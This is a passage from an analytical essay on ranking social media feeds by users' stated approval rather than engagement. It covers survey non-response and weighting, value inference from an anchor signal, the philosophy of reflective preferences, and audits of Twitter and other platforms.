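Post B overtakes Post A when 0.50 + 0.70k exceeds 0.75 + 0.25k, which happens when k is more than 0.25 / 0.45, or about 0.56. Post C overtakes Post A when k is more than 0.52 / 0.35, or about 1.49. Post C never overtakes Post B, which scores higher on both measures.

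A weight of 0.56 on approval is enough to change the top post, even though a reply has a weight of 10, because approval is common and replies, like reports on X, are rare. The predicted probability of a reply differs by only 0.04 between Posts A and B, while predicted approval differs by 0.45. A term's influence on the order depends on its weight multiplied by how much it varies between posts.

An imprecise approval model also has less influence on the ranking than a precise one. With little data, the model's predictions might be only half as far from an average of 0.5 as they were before, which gives 0.375 for Post A, 0.60 for Post B and 0.55 for Post C. Then k would have to be 1.11 for Post B to overtake Post A, and 2.97 for Post C to do so. A company could keep k at 1, announce that it takes approval into account, and still show the angry post first because its approval model is poor.

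Someone has to choose k, as with the weight on replies. The purest version of Christiano's proposal avoids this choice by dropping engagement. But Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values Means Picking the Right Metrics* warns that optimising only for survey responses is likely to fail in predictable ways, and recommends combining them with other user research.

### Very few answers

Kuaishou shows its questionnaire on about 0.5 per cent of video views, and users respond to fewer than 2 per cent of the questionnaires. It therefore gets at most one answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, someone who watches 200 videos a day would answer about once every 50 days.

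At Kuaishou's rate, a billion views would still produce up to 100,000 answers, enough to learn that people rarely approve of misleading headlines. But the company would learn very little about any one post. Estimating approval of a post to within about 10 percentage points takes about 100 answers, which means at least a million views. A post with a friend's news might reach 200 people, so it will probably never get an answer, and the model has to predict approval of it from answers about other posts.

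A platform could survey users more often, but surveys interrupt people. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019), which describes how LinkedIn runs surveys inside its product, stresses that a company must limit how many each user receives as it adds surveys. It cites an average response rate of 0.75 per cent for online surveys, compared with 4.4 per cent for postal surveys.

The scarcity of answers also causes trouble in training. If one model learns from both behaviour and answers, and every example counts equally, the answers have about a ten-thousandth of the influence. Li and colleagues therefore give the answers a small, separate set of parameters that behavioural data can't change, and feed the output into the main ranking model. Removing this part of the system reduced performance more than removing any other.

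In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, the share of satisfied answers rose by 0.9 and 0.5 per cent compared with the existing system, and the share of dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7 and 1.1 per cent. Viewing time rose by about half a per cent. The gains are small, but Kuaishou had already tuned the existing system heavily, and the result shows that even one answer per 10,000 views can improve a ranking.

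### The people who answer are different

The few people who answer may also differ from those who don't. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) measures this difference for customer-service conversations, using a model that estimated satisfaction from every transcript. The estimates averaged 3.62 for the 537 conversations the customer had rated and 2.91 for the 8,343 without a rating. The overall average was about 2.95, so a company that looked only at the rated conversations would have overestimated satisfaction by about 0.67 points.

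The researchers could check their model only against customers who gave ratings, so the figure for those who didn't depends on the model working equally well for them. A feed may also differ from a helpline, since people annoyed by a post might be more likely to answer than people who are content. Still, the gap is large enough that no company should assume its respondents are typical.

The usual remedy is inverse propensity weighting. A second model estimates each person's probability of answering, and each answer is weighted in inverse proportion to that probability. Suppose a company surveys 500 keen users and 500 reluctant ones about a post. Ten per cent of the keen users answer, and 80 per cent of those approve. Two per cent of the reluctant users answer, and half of those approve.

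| Group | Surveyed | Answers | Approving answers | Weight per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen users | 500 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Reluctant users | 500 | 10 | 5 | 50 |

The raw approval rate is 45 out of 60, or 75 per cent. The weighted rate is (40 × 10 + 5 × 50) / 1,000, or 65 per cent, which is correct if the people who answered are typical of their group. Weighting also makes the estimate noisier, raising the standard error from about 6 points to about 8, because each reluctant user who answers now stands for 50 people.

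The condition about each group is hard to satisfy. Suppose reluctant users who approved of the post answer 3 per cent of the time and those who disapproved answer 1 per cent of the time. If they are evenly split, the overall response rate is still 2 per cent, so the weights stay the same. But about three quarters of the reluctant users' answers are favourable, so the weighted estimate is 77.5 per cent instead of the true 65, and the survey data would not reveal the error.

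Yu and colleagues tested this kind of weighting at TikTok. Their satisfaction model predicts which users would answer "I don't like it". They measured its accuracy as the probability that it scores a randomly chosen "I don't like it" higher than a randomly chosen other answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Weighting raised the model's accuracy from 0.742 to 0.766. Among the quarter of users least likely to respond, accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.855.

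They also measured calibration, meaning whether predicted probabilities match actual rates. A model with badly calibrated predictions can still put posts in the right order, but calibration matters once a company adds predicted approval to an engagement score. If every predicted approval is half what it should be, the effect is the same as halving k. The weighted satisfaction model went from predicting 6 per cent too many dislikes to predicting 5 per cent too few, which is hardly an improvement. For a survey about sexual content, the error fell from 15 per cent to 2 per cent overall, but among the quarter of users least likely to answer, the model still predicted only about half the actual number of complaints.

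All of these tests compare predictions with answers, so they include only people who answered at least once. The weighting works better for people who seldom answer. That result is encouraging, but it can't show that the model's predictions are accurate for people who never answer.

A/B tests don't solve the problem either if the ranking itself changes who answers, as *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) explains. Suppose 60 per cent of users are satisfied under both the old ranking and the new one. Everybody answers 5 per cent of the time under the old ranking, but dissatisfied users answer only 3 per cent of the time under the new one. Measured satisfaction then rises from 60 to 71 per cent, although no more users are satisfied. Kuaishou's results give the shares of satisfied and dissatisfied answers but no response rate, so a change in who answered could account for part of its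 gain, which was less than 1 per cent.

### Predicting for people nobody has asked

Most users will never answer a survey about most kinds of post, so the model has to rely on answers from people who have. *Simple Surveys* (2019) points out that recommender systems have always predicted people's ratings of a huge number of items from a few quick answers. If people who follow the same accounts as Maria and skip the same videos usually approve of long explainers, the model predicts that Maria will too.

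It is hard to tell whether such a model has learned about Maria or about people like her. Yu and colleagues found that the three inputs that mattered most to their survey model were language, region and device. Some of this may reflect differences in how groups answer surveys. If Portuguese speakers tend to give generous answers, the model will predict higher approval for every post they see. That makes the model look more accurate across all users, but it does little for any one user's feed, because raising every post's score by the same amount leaves the order unchanged.

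A better test would take two posts that the same person had judged and check whether the model put them in the right order. Yu and colleagues couldn't run it because hardly anyone had answered a survey about more than one video, so they used behaviour instead. For the satisfaction survey, they checked whether the model could pick out the videos each user had liked, shared or saved. For the other surveys, they checked whether it could pick out those the user had disliked or reported. Accuracy on the satisfaction survey rose from 0.700 to 0.717 with the full set of improvements.

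TikTok trained a model on stated preferences because behaviour is an unreliable guide to them, but then had to use behaviour to test whether the model worked for individuals. This weakens the case for predicting each person's own approval, because the test would penalise a model for correctly predicting that someone regrets a video they liked. A company could test the model better by paying a few thousand people to judge 50 posts each. They would not be typical users, but their judgements would at least show how much individual taste the model captures.

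### Inferring value from one reliable signal

Another approach avoids surveys almost entirely. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) treats the value of a recommendation as a hidden variable, V, which is 1 if the user values the item and 0 if not. V affects what the user does. The aim is to estimate the probability that V is 1 given everything the user did, and to use that probability as the objective instead of a sum with hand-picked weights.

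To do this, they need one behaviour whose meaning they are confident about, which they call an anchor. For Twitter's notifications about tweets, the anchor was tapping "See less often". They assumed that nobody taps this on a notification they value.

A simplified example shows why one anchor can be enough. Suppose people tap "See less often" on 10 per cent of the notifications that they open and don't value, and on none of those they value. If they tap it on 1 per cent of the notifications that they open and reply to, then a tenth of that group must be of no value and nine tenths must be valuable. If they tap it on 6 per cent of those they open and leave quickly, only 40 per cent of that group is valuable. In general, for any pattern of behaviour b:

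P(V = 0 given b) = P(tap given b) / P(tap given b and V = 0)

The logs give the numerator. They don't directly give the denominator, 10 per cent in the example, because nobody observes V. Milli and colleagues estimate it by comparing notifications that Twitter sent at random with those its algorithm chose. They assume that none of the random notifications had value and that half of the chosen ones did. They describe the method as a rough heuristic.

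They also have to specify which behaviours depend on which others. At first their model treated opening a notification as evidence against its value, with a probability of 0.44 where 0.5 would be neutral. The reason was that people usually open a notification before they decide to see fewer like it, so taps were more common among opened notifications. Once the model allowed for this, the probability rose to 0.69. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* gives these results for the final model, among others:

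| What the user did | Estimated probability that they valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Turned notifications off | 0 |
| Clicked on it | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0.77 |
| Followed a link | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.93 |
| Marked it as a favourite | 0.95 |
| Retweeted it | 0.96 |
| Stayed on it for over 20 seconds | 0.99 |

The order is mostly plausible, and nobody had to choose it. But the figure for replies is surprisingly high, given how poorly replies matched people's values in the later study of X's feed. This may be because notifications bring more replies between friends, or the anchor could be responsible. Someone arguing with a stranger wants to see the next reply, so they don't tap "See less often", and the model counts the quarrel as valuable even if they regret it the next day.

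People who never use the button cause a similar error. If they also reply a lot, replies will look more valuable than they are. This is another form of non-response, and the available data again aren't enough to detect it.

Li and colleagues treat longer viewing as a sign that Kuaishou's users were better off. Milli and colleagues take the opposite view and deliberately report no engagement figures. They argue that if value differs from engagement, a rise in engagement can't show that a measure of value is right. They suggest checking instead whether estimated value predicts people's survey answers. This is a good way to combine the two methods, since a few thousand answers may be too few to train a good ranking model but are enough to show that an anchor gives the wrong value for replies.

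### The comparison with reward models

The best-known use of predicted approval is in training AI systems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and Brown trained software to play Atari games and control simulated robots without giving it the score. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one they thought better. A reward model learned to predict those choices, and the software learned to maximise the predicted reward. The researchers needed feedback on only about 0.1 per cent of the software's interactions. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied the same method to pairs of written summaries, and chatbot developers have since used it widely.

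Ranking a feed by predicted approval closely resembles training a language model on human feedback. In both cases people judge a small sample, a model predicts how they would have judged the rest, and the system optimises the predictions. Both need fresh judgements as the system changes, partly because a system that optimises a model's predictions will also exploit the model's errors. Li and colleagues adapted a language-model method, direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The original method compares the model being trained with a fixed earlier version. They replaced the fixed version with one that keeps learning from new questionnaires, because people's tastes in videos change too fast for a fixed version to stay useful.

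Reward models usually learn from comparisons, whereas feed surveys usually ask about one post at a time. The standard formula gives each item a reward, r, and assumes that:

P(item 1 preferred to item 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If r is the logarithm of the odds of approval, Post B (0.70) beats Post A (0.25) in about 88 per cent of comparisons. B would also win about 88 per cent of the time if people approved of only 7 per cent of posts like B and 1 per cent of posts like A. Comparisons can therefore show which post to put first, but not whether either was worth showing. This matters little for a chatbot, which has to reply with something, but it matters for a feed, which can stop or show a notice that there is nothing new worth seeing.

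A more serious difference is who does the judging. AI companies can pay people to judge every summary they receive, so non-response is a small problem. They can also write instructions about what makes a summary good and expect a stranger to apply them reasonably well. But only Maria can say whether she was glad to see her cousin's wedding photographs, and she answers about once every 50 days. A platform could hire people to judge whether posts are accurate or well made, or predict the verdict of a moderator whom users trust, but neither is the same as Maria's approval.

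Optimising for predicted approval is in one respect easier for a feed than for a language model. A language model can produce almost any text, including a vast number of outputs that the reward model overrates. A ranking system can only choose from the few thousand posts in its pool, which limits how badly errors in the approval model can distort the ranking, at least until producers start writing posts to suit the model.

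## Whose approval, of what, and when: the difficulty of specifying it

A company that decides to train on approval still has to choose whom to survey, about what, and when. It could ask a user whether she is glad to have seen a post, or ask about her whole month. It could ask a fact-checker. It could also wait three weeks, tell the user that the story was false, and then ask her. The company could call all of these answers approval, but each survey would produce different labels and therefore a different objective.

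Four posts that Maria might see in one evening illustrate the differences. The first is a report on a famine, which upsets her but is important. The second is a false story that the city council has banned Christmas lights, which she enjoys and believes. The third is a cruel joke about supporters of the party she opposes, which she still likes after thinking about whether she should. The fourth is an hour-long lecture on statistics, which she is pleased to find in her feed but never plays.

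### Who judges

Maria is the natural judge of her own feed, but a panel of paid raters can carefully assess every post the company sends them. Their instructions, however, will reflect the company's own idea of a good post. If raters are told to look for informative posts rather than entertaining ones, they will favour the lecture over the joke.

Experts are better judges of fact. A fact-checker would reject the story about the Christmas lights, and if Maria wants her news to be true, that helps her get what she wants. She sets the aim and the expert judges whether a post meets it. This doesn't help with the joke, because the joke makes no factual claim and a political scientist has no special authority over what Maria should laugh at.

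The company could also ask a random sample of the public whether it is good for people to see the joke. That changes the question from what is good for Maria to what is good for everyone, and it gives majorities power over minorities. In a country where 70 per cent of people disapprove of videos about gay life, ranking by public approval would hide them from the people who most want them. A bridging score, which is high only when groups that usually disagree both approve, would also hide the videos if those groups disagreed about them.

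### What they judge

Facebook and Kuaishou survey users about a single item, but the result still depends on which showings the company counts. Suppose a user plays 2 per cent of the lectures in her feed and is glad about 95 per cent of those. Her approval of lectures would be 0.95 if the company surveyed only people who had started watching, but 0.019 if it counted every showing and scored unplayed lectures as zero.

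Separate answers, like separate scores, also don't capture the effect of repetition. Maria may be glad to see one famine report in an evening but regret seeing the tenth.

People do seem to think about balance when they have a whole feed to arrange. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, researchers at the University of Maryland recruited Americans aged 18 to 24 who get news from social media. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight different posts from the same categories, according to how much they would like similar posts in an ideal feed. The researchers kept only those who had engaged with low-quality news but given that category one coin at most. In hour-long interviews, twenty of these people then arranged a feed for a fictional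 liberal activist, undecided teenager or young conservative, choosing from 15 posts.

The twenty participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but did not reliably engage with them more. The feeds they arranged resembled a ranking by total engagement less than random feeds did. They put more trustworthy sources near the top, while mixing left and right about as much as the engagement ranking did. One participant placed Fox News next to CNN so that the reader wouldn't be "constantly bombarded with one kind of content". Another hesitated over a post that was accurate but seemed likely to set the parties against each other. A survey about single posts would miss the first participant's preference, because it concerns two posts together.

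The study can't show how common the gap between engagement and stated preference is, because the researchers deliberately excluded the four people who didn't have one. Their threshold was also generous. Ten coins spread evenly over eight posts gives each post 1.25, so someone who spent one coin on a post may not have wanted to avoid posts of that kind. The engagement ranking was crude too, since it ordered posts by their original totals on Facebook, regardless of who was reading. But twenty detailed interviews are decent evidence for the narrower claim that people weigh posts against each other when they build a feed.

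Vendrov and Nixon, in an essay on making recommender systems serve what users value, suggest asking users to judge a longer period. A platform would send users a monthly summary of how they had divided their time between politics, sport, entertainment and education, and let them set the division they would prefer. Maria might learn that the feed had offered her forty lectures and she had opened one. Judgements about a month are probably wiser than judgements about a single post, but they make much poorer training data. Someone who sees 200 posts a day sees 6,000 a month, and a single answer about all of them gives the company little idea which to change.

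### Before, just after or weeks later

A platform could ask people what they want before they see anything, and then rank posts by how well they fit the description. This avoids relying on snap reactions, but people have to know what they want and put it into words. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, call the difficulty of doing so the "articulation gap".

Researchers asked 400 X users in the United States to describe a feed they would like, then randomly assigned each person to one of two ways of writing a second description. A chatbot interviewed one group about the purpose of the feed, then its topics, then the qualities of a good post. The other group got written advice to consider much the same things. A language model used each description to select and rank posts from a pool of up to 20,000 from Bluesky, a social network that lets users build their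 own feeds. Participants rated the top twenty posts for each of their two descriptions and said which feed they preferred.

| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Written advice made little difference, and many people in that group could hardly tell their two feeds apart. The interview helped because the chatbot asked about things people had left out. One person wanted news of "my community" but didn't say where that was until the chatbot asked. A sports fan who hadn't named any sports got a first feed full of soccer, which they disliked. Still, nearly three in ten people preferred the feed from before the interview. Some found the new one repetitive, and others had asked for such specific posts that few were available.

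In a result that matters for measuring approval, the study also found that people who had done the interview rated all the posts lower, including those selected by their first description. For the first-description posts, the odds of a higher rating were 1.36 times as great among people who had received only written advice. Popowski and colleagues think the interview made people more exacting because they had to consider what they wanted.

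This change in standards affected ratings more than the improvement in the feed did. Among people who had the interview, the odds of a higher rating were only 1.28 times as high for posts in the second feed as for posts in the first. A platform that compared the two methods' average ratings in an A/B test would therefore probably have rejected the interview, even though the people who had it tended to prefer the feed it produced.

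Most platforms ask users about a post just after they see it, while they still remember it. Weeks later, Maria's distress at the famine report will have faded, and she may know whether reading it led her to do anything. But she will have forgotten most of what she saw that evening, and the posts she does remember won't be typical. The company could show her a post again, but she would then be judging it partly on a fresh reaction. Waiting also doesn't help with the false story, because if nobody corrects it, Maria may still be just as glad of it in a month.

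### What the judge knows

If Maria learns that the council never banned the lights, she will probably be sorry the feed showed her the story. Her answers could also change if she learned how many lectures she has left unplayed, or what the feed would have shown instead. Surveys rarely include that alternative, although it is hard to judge whether a post was a good choice without knowing what else was available.

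Nobody can supply every relevant fact, so someone has to choose which ones to include. Whoever writes the note under the famine report could mention that aid reached a million people last month, or that two million people got none. Both could be true, and they might push Maria's answer in opposite directions. A company that controls the notes can therefore influence the approval it measures.

People who know what they want may also lack the information to choose it. Two of the twenty participants in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* set out to build educational, trustworthy feeds but didn't know which American news outlets were reliable, and they ended up with feeds much like the engagement ranking. Labels showing each outlet's record might have fixed this. Two others imitated an engagement ranking on purpose because they approached the task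 as a social media company would. Telling them more clearly whose interests to serve might have changed their feeds, whereas more information about news outlets would not have.

### The words of the question

Suppose Maria's friend posts that his father has died. Maria doesn't enjoy the post or want more like it, but she is glad she saw it and thinks it was worth her time. A model trained on her answers to "Do you want to see more posts like this?" would learn to hide posts about bereavement from her.

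The wording of the question affects what people compare a post with. If Maria is asked whether a post was "worth your time", she has to compare it with whatever else she might have been doing, which is a low standard on a dull train journey. If she is asked whether it was "a good choice", she has to compare it with other posts. If she is asked about her "ideal" feed, the Maryland researchers' term, she may think of the person she would like to be. Even Popowski and colleagues, who report how many posts people "approved", had them answer on a scale from "strongly dislike" to "strongly like". That scale works well enough for a feed about cooking, but the famine report would score badly on it.

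Questions about feelings carry a similar risk. Vendrov and Nixon propose that a recommender could aim partly for the emotional state a user wants to be in, for example by filtering out text that predictably makes people angry. They also note that anger is sometimes warranted, as it was over the failure to prepare for Hurricane Katrina, and that such a filter might wrongly dampen it. The filter would also disadvantage political positions that tend to upset people, whether or not those positions were right.

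### One evening, six specifications

With only three options for each of the five choices, there are 243 ways to specify approval. The table shows six of them, with plausible answers for the four posts.

| Who answers, when and with what question | Famine report | False story | Cruel joke | Unplayed lecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, just after: "Did you enjoy this?" | No | Yes | Yes | No |
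| Maria, just after: "Are you glad this was in your feed?" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maria, a month later: the same question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maria, a month later, with corrections and a record of what she played | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A professional rater: "Is this accurate and well made?" | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The people it is about: "Are you glad others saw this?" | Yes | No | No | Does not apply |

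Maria's verdict on the famine report depends on the wording, and her verdict on the false story depends on whether she knows it is false. She gives up on the lecture only when she sees how many other lectures she has ignored. For these four posts, a month's delay alone doesn't change her verdicts.

The joke is a different sort of problem, because Maria approves of it however the company asks her. If showing it to her is wrong, the company won't find out by questioning her more carefully. It would have to ask somebody else, or decide that some posts should rank low even when the reader wants them.

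### Wanting to want something

The lecture raises an older puzzle about people who don't do what they say they want to do. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described them by distinguishing first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as watch another cat video, from second-order desires, which are desires to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition, in his terms, is the wish for a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves you to act. He illustrated the difference between a second-order desire and a volition with a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want the craving to make him take the drug.

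Maria's approval of the lecture might reflect either kind of wish. She may want her interest in statistics to prevail over her interest in cats this evening, in which case a feed that offered the lecture and held back the cat videos would help her. Or she may merely like the idea of being someone who enjoys statistics, without wanting to spend tonight on it. In both cases she would say she was glad to see the lecture. The app could distinguish the two better by asking her to give something up. For example, it could offer to hide all other videos until she has watched ten minutes of the lecture, and see whether she accepts.

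Frankfurt contrasted an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but doesn't want to act on that desire, with a wanton, who has no view about which desire he wants to act on. He used the term for creatures that have no such views about anything, but most people probably have none about most posts. Maria has never considered whether she wants to act on a desire to watch a dog fall off a sofa. If she is asked in a survey, she will make up an answer on the spot, and a model trained on thousands of such answers will predict what people say in surveys without reflecting any settled view.

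Second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, shouldn't always take priority either. A gay teenager from a strict religious family may watch videos about gay life and wish he didn't want to. A feed that predicted this wish and removed the videos would be imposing his family's values on him. He may also wish he could stop feeling ashamed, which is a desire about his second-order desire, and there is no obvious reason to consider only the first two levels.

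In Frankfurt's later articles, as the philosopher Scanlon describes them, the solution is that an agent has the will he wants when he identifies wholeheartedly with some of these higher-order attitudes rather than others. Scanlon thinks this shifts the emphasis from when a desire counts as a person's own to an ideal of psychic health. The boy doesn't meet that ideal. A single survey answer would hide this, but asking him on several occasions would reveal more. If his answers changed depending on who he had been spending time with, the platform would have good reason not to treat any one of them as what he really wants.

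### Approval after reflection

Many people who want feeds to serve users better have in mind something like reflective approval, the approval a person would give with relevant information and time to think. Vendrov and Nixon define their version, "extrapolated volition", as what users would want to do if they had more information and more time to deliberate.

Some philosophers hold a general theory of this kind, called idealising subjectivism, on which something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealised version of that person would value it. On this view, the idealised Maria's attitude makes the thing valuable for the real Maria; she isn't recognising a value that was already there. The theory is attractive because Maria can be mistaken about what is good for her without being measured against anybody else's values.

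Idealising Maria's approval works best where she has made a factual mistake. She reads the story about the Christmas lights partly because she wants to know what the council is doing, and the story misinforms her. An idealised Maria who knows this only has to apply a preference that the real one already has. The joke is harder because an idealised Maria might have more sympathy for the people it mocks, or a better understanding of the harm their party does, and it isn't obvious which of these counts as the improvement.

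Critics of the theory object that if idealised attitudes are what make things valuable, there is no independent answer against which to check the method of idealising. When Maria wants to know the time, she has reason to trust someone with an accurate watch because there is a correct time for the watch to match. Without such a standard, someone has to decide that calm reflection counts and brainwashing doesn't, and that decision draws on values the theory was supposed to provide.

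The outcome may also depend on the order of events. Suppose Maria is undecided about eating meat and will eventually both watch footage from a slaughterhouse and spend a week with a farmer she comes to admire. She might become a vegetarian if she watches the footage first, but not if she meets the farmer first. Both versions of her would have the same information, and neither is obviously the real one. It is also unclear why Maria should defer to a version of herself who knew every relevant fact about every post, since that version would be so unlike her.

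A reasonable reply is to idealise a person's judgement in small steps, each of which the person would accept now. Maria would probably agree that she judges posts better when she is rested than at one in the morning, and better when she knows which stories are false. Acting on that doesn't require a complete theory of the ideal Maria. This approach works well for false stories and late-night scrolling, but it won't settle whether she should enjoy the joke, because people who disagree about the joke will also disagree about which step comes next.

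Even the modest version describes something nobody can observe. Ten minutes' reflection on each of 200 posts would take Maria more than 33 hours a day. A company can get her to reflect on a few, but in helping her it may give her the answer. Popowski and colleagues found that participants interviewed by a chatbot often adopted its suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them. They conclude that people often construct their preferences during the interview instead of retrieving them from memory.

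The company therefore has to approximate, for example by sending a small sample of users a delayed question about particular posts, along with any corrections that have appeared since. This would cost little and would catch the false story. It would miss people who had forgotten the post or left the platform, and those who did reply would have had more time to think about the post but no particular reason to do so.

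A deliberating panel is more thorough. The company would pick users at random, pay them to spend a weekend hearing and discussing arguments from several sides, and then ask for their verdicts. If 300 people each judged the same 100 posts, they would produce 30,000 careful judgements but cover only those 100 posts. A panel is therefore better suited to questions about kinds of post, such as whether feeds should show jokes about opponents. Its verdict would also come from strangers who had talked to each other, perhaps led by the more fluent speakers, and Maria might reach a different conclusion after a weekend of her own.

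The company could learn a lot by comparing the results of these methods. If delayed questions, corrected questions and two separate panels all produced similar verdicts on a kind of post, it would hardly matter that nobody had observed the ideal. But if two panels disagreed about the joke after hearing the same arguments in a different order, there may be no reflective approval of the joke for a model to predict.

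### Respectable answers

When surveyed, people may say they want what they think they ought to want. When describing an ideal feed, eleven of the twenty participants in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy, and only five mentioned entertainment. Perhaps young Americans care more about accuracy than about fun, but it is at least as likely that spending an hour with a researcher made their answers more public-spirited. The researchers used fictional readers partly to reduce the pressure to give such answers, though people may be stricter about a stranger's reading than about their own.

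The coin task was a better safeguard because it made people give up one kind of post to get more of another, and it never labelled any posts as low in quality. A platform could do something similar by letting users divide a fixed number of places in the feed among kinds of post. If Maria gives five places in fifty to lectures and plays none for a month, the platform could show her the record and ask whether she wants to keep those places.

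Maria's failure to watch doesn't prove that she was insincere. Frankfurt's unwilling addict sincerely wants to stop taking the drug, even though he takes it every day. Maria can use the record to revise her answer, but it would be a mistake for the platform to do that for her.

### Who gets to overrule the user

A related complaint is that ranking by approval is paternalistic. Paternalism roughly means overriding or ignoring someone's judgement for their own good. If Maria asks for fewer cat videos, a feed that shows her fewer isn't paternalistic by that definition. It follows her judgement, even if she would have clicked on the videos on impulse.

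The complaint becomes more serious as the approval becomes more idealised. Suppose the model predicts that Maria would disapprove of the joke if she knew more about the people it mocks, and hides it for that reason. She doesn't disapprove of it now and may never do so. She also can't check the prediction, because it is about a better-informed version of her that doesn't exist. A company could attribute its own political or commercial preferences to that version of her, and she couldn't prove it wrong.

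Defenders can correctly reply that engagement ranking also disregards her judgement, but that doesn't justify hiding the joke. A better answer is to let the user see and reverse any step that goes beyond what she has said. The platform could tell Maria that it has moved corrected stories down, and give her a switch to move them back up. Reflective approval would then determine a suggested setting, which she could override using her present judgement.

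### People nobody asks

Maria's feed still affects people who have no say in it and aren't surveyed about it. Her approval of the joke doesn't reflect how it affects the people it mocks. If a parent is glad to have read a false story about vaccines, the story may still harm a neighbour's child. A feed can also harm people by leaving something out. If users tire of famine reports and the feed shows fewer of them, fewer people will give money to the starving or press their government to act.

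Giving users more control can make this worse. Popowski and colleagues warn that people could build feeds that exclude all news, or all news that challenges them. They also describe a danger to people with small followings, who can reasonably expect few strangers to read their posts. On Bluesky, a user can build a feed that collects such posts from across the network and publish it to a large audience that wants someone to harass. The feed could harm the people who wrote the posts even if every subscriber approved of every post. Popowski and colleagues suggest a privacy setting that would stop software from collecting an account's posts but still let people browse the account.

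Engagement ranking also ignores third parties, so this omission is no reason to prefer it to predicted approval. But a platform can't meet all its responsibilities by predicting approval more accurately, because even a perfect model of what users would say after a year's reflection would cover only their opinions of their own feeds.

Surveying more people helps only a little. Suppose 50,000 people see a post ridiculing a named woman, and 90 per cent of them approve of it. A random survey of 10,000 of the platform's 100 million users would have a one in 10,000 chance of including her. Even if it did, her answer would count as one disapproval, although she may have lost far more from the post than any reader gained. Weighing her loss against the readers' amusement requires a judgement about how much each matters, which a count of approvals cannot provide.

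The platform could instead seek out the people a post is about and give their answers extra weight. This would protect the woman, but it would also protect a minister who wants to hide an accurate report of his corruption. Both would disapprove of the posts about them, so the platform can't use their disapproval to determine which of them has been wronged. It needs a rule about harassment and falsehood to separate the two cases, and it can treat a complaint from either person as a reason to check the post against that rule.

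## Experiments that rank by what people say they want

Each public experiment tests part of the approval proposal. One team rearranged tweets that people had already judged. Researchers at Meta added predicted survey answers to an otherwise unchanged ranking system. Several university teams re-ranked live feeds, but by criteria they had chosen themselves.

### Ten tweets from each feed

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports an audit of Twitter that Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and four colleagues ran in February 2023. They recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their ranked feed while covering the page so they couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected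 the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Comparing the two sets shows roughly what effect engagement ranking has beyond people's own choice of whom to follow.

Participants then judged all the tweets from both feeds, mixed together in random order. For each one, they rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If they considered it political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it affected their view of people on the left and right. Finally, they answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. The survey took about half an hour and paid $10. People could take part up to four times, and the researchers collected 1,730 sets of answers.

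The audit reports differences in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread in participants' averages for the chronological feed. Compared with that feed, the engagement feed was 0.24 standard deviations more partisan, and its tweets expressed 0.24 more hostility towards their authors' political opponents and 0.47 more anger. After reading them, people felt 0.17 worse about the other side and 0.08 better about their own.

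These effects look smaller in ordinary units. About 8.5 per cent of tweets in the chronological feed were hostile to the author's opponents, against 11.6 per cent in the engagement feed, which is one extra hostile tweet in every 32. Feelings towards the other side changed by about 0.04 on a scale from −2 to 2, counting non-political tweets as having no effect. People answered straight after each tweet, so their answers don't show whether anyone's attitudes had changed by the next day.

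Readers can misjudge an author's mood, especially when they disagree with the author, so the researchers had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets as well. Its labels also showed more anger (by 0.55 standard deviations) and more hostility (by 0.25) in the engagement feed.

Overall, participants wanted the engagement feed's tweets 0.06 standard deviations more than the chronological feed's, but they wanted its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less. If "yes" counts as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, political tweets averaged 0.47 in the engagement feed and 0.52 in the chronological feed, so participants said yes to political tweets much more often than no in both feeds.

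The order of the questions may have affected this result. People answered questions about anger and hostility just before saying whether they wanted to see similar tweets. Someone who has just labelled a tweet as an attack on the other side may be less willing to say they want more like it. The engagement feed contained more such tweets, so any such effect would have lowered its scores more.

### A stated-preference feed that nobody used

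After the survey, Milli, Carroll and colleagues also built a third feed from the answers. They ranked the roughly twenty tweets each person had judged, with "yes" first, then "indifferent", then "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. They calculated the effects of this feed from answers they already had. Twitter never deployed the feed, and no participant scrolled through it.

The table compares each feed with the chronological one, in standard deviations. The last column shows a variant that subtracts half a point from any tweet hostile to its author's opponents. The supplement to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* describes this variant.

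| Outcome | Engagement feed | Stated-preference feed | Variant that penalises hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the author's opponents | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's feeling towards the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Reader's feeling towards their own side | +0.08 | +0.09 | 0.00 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
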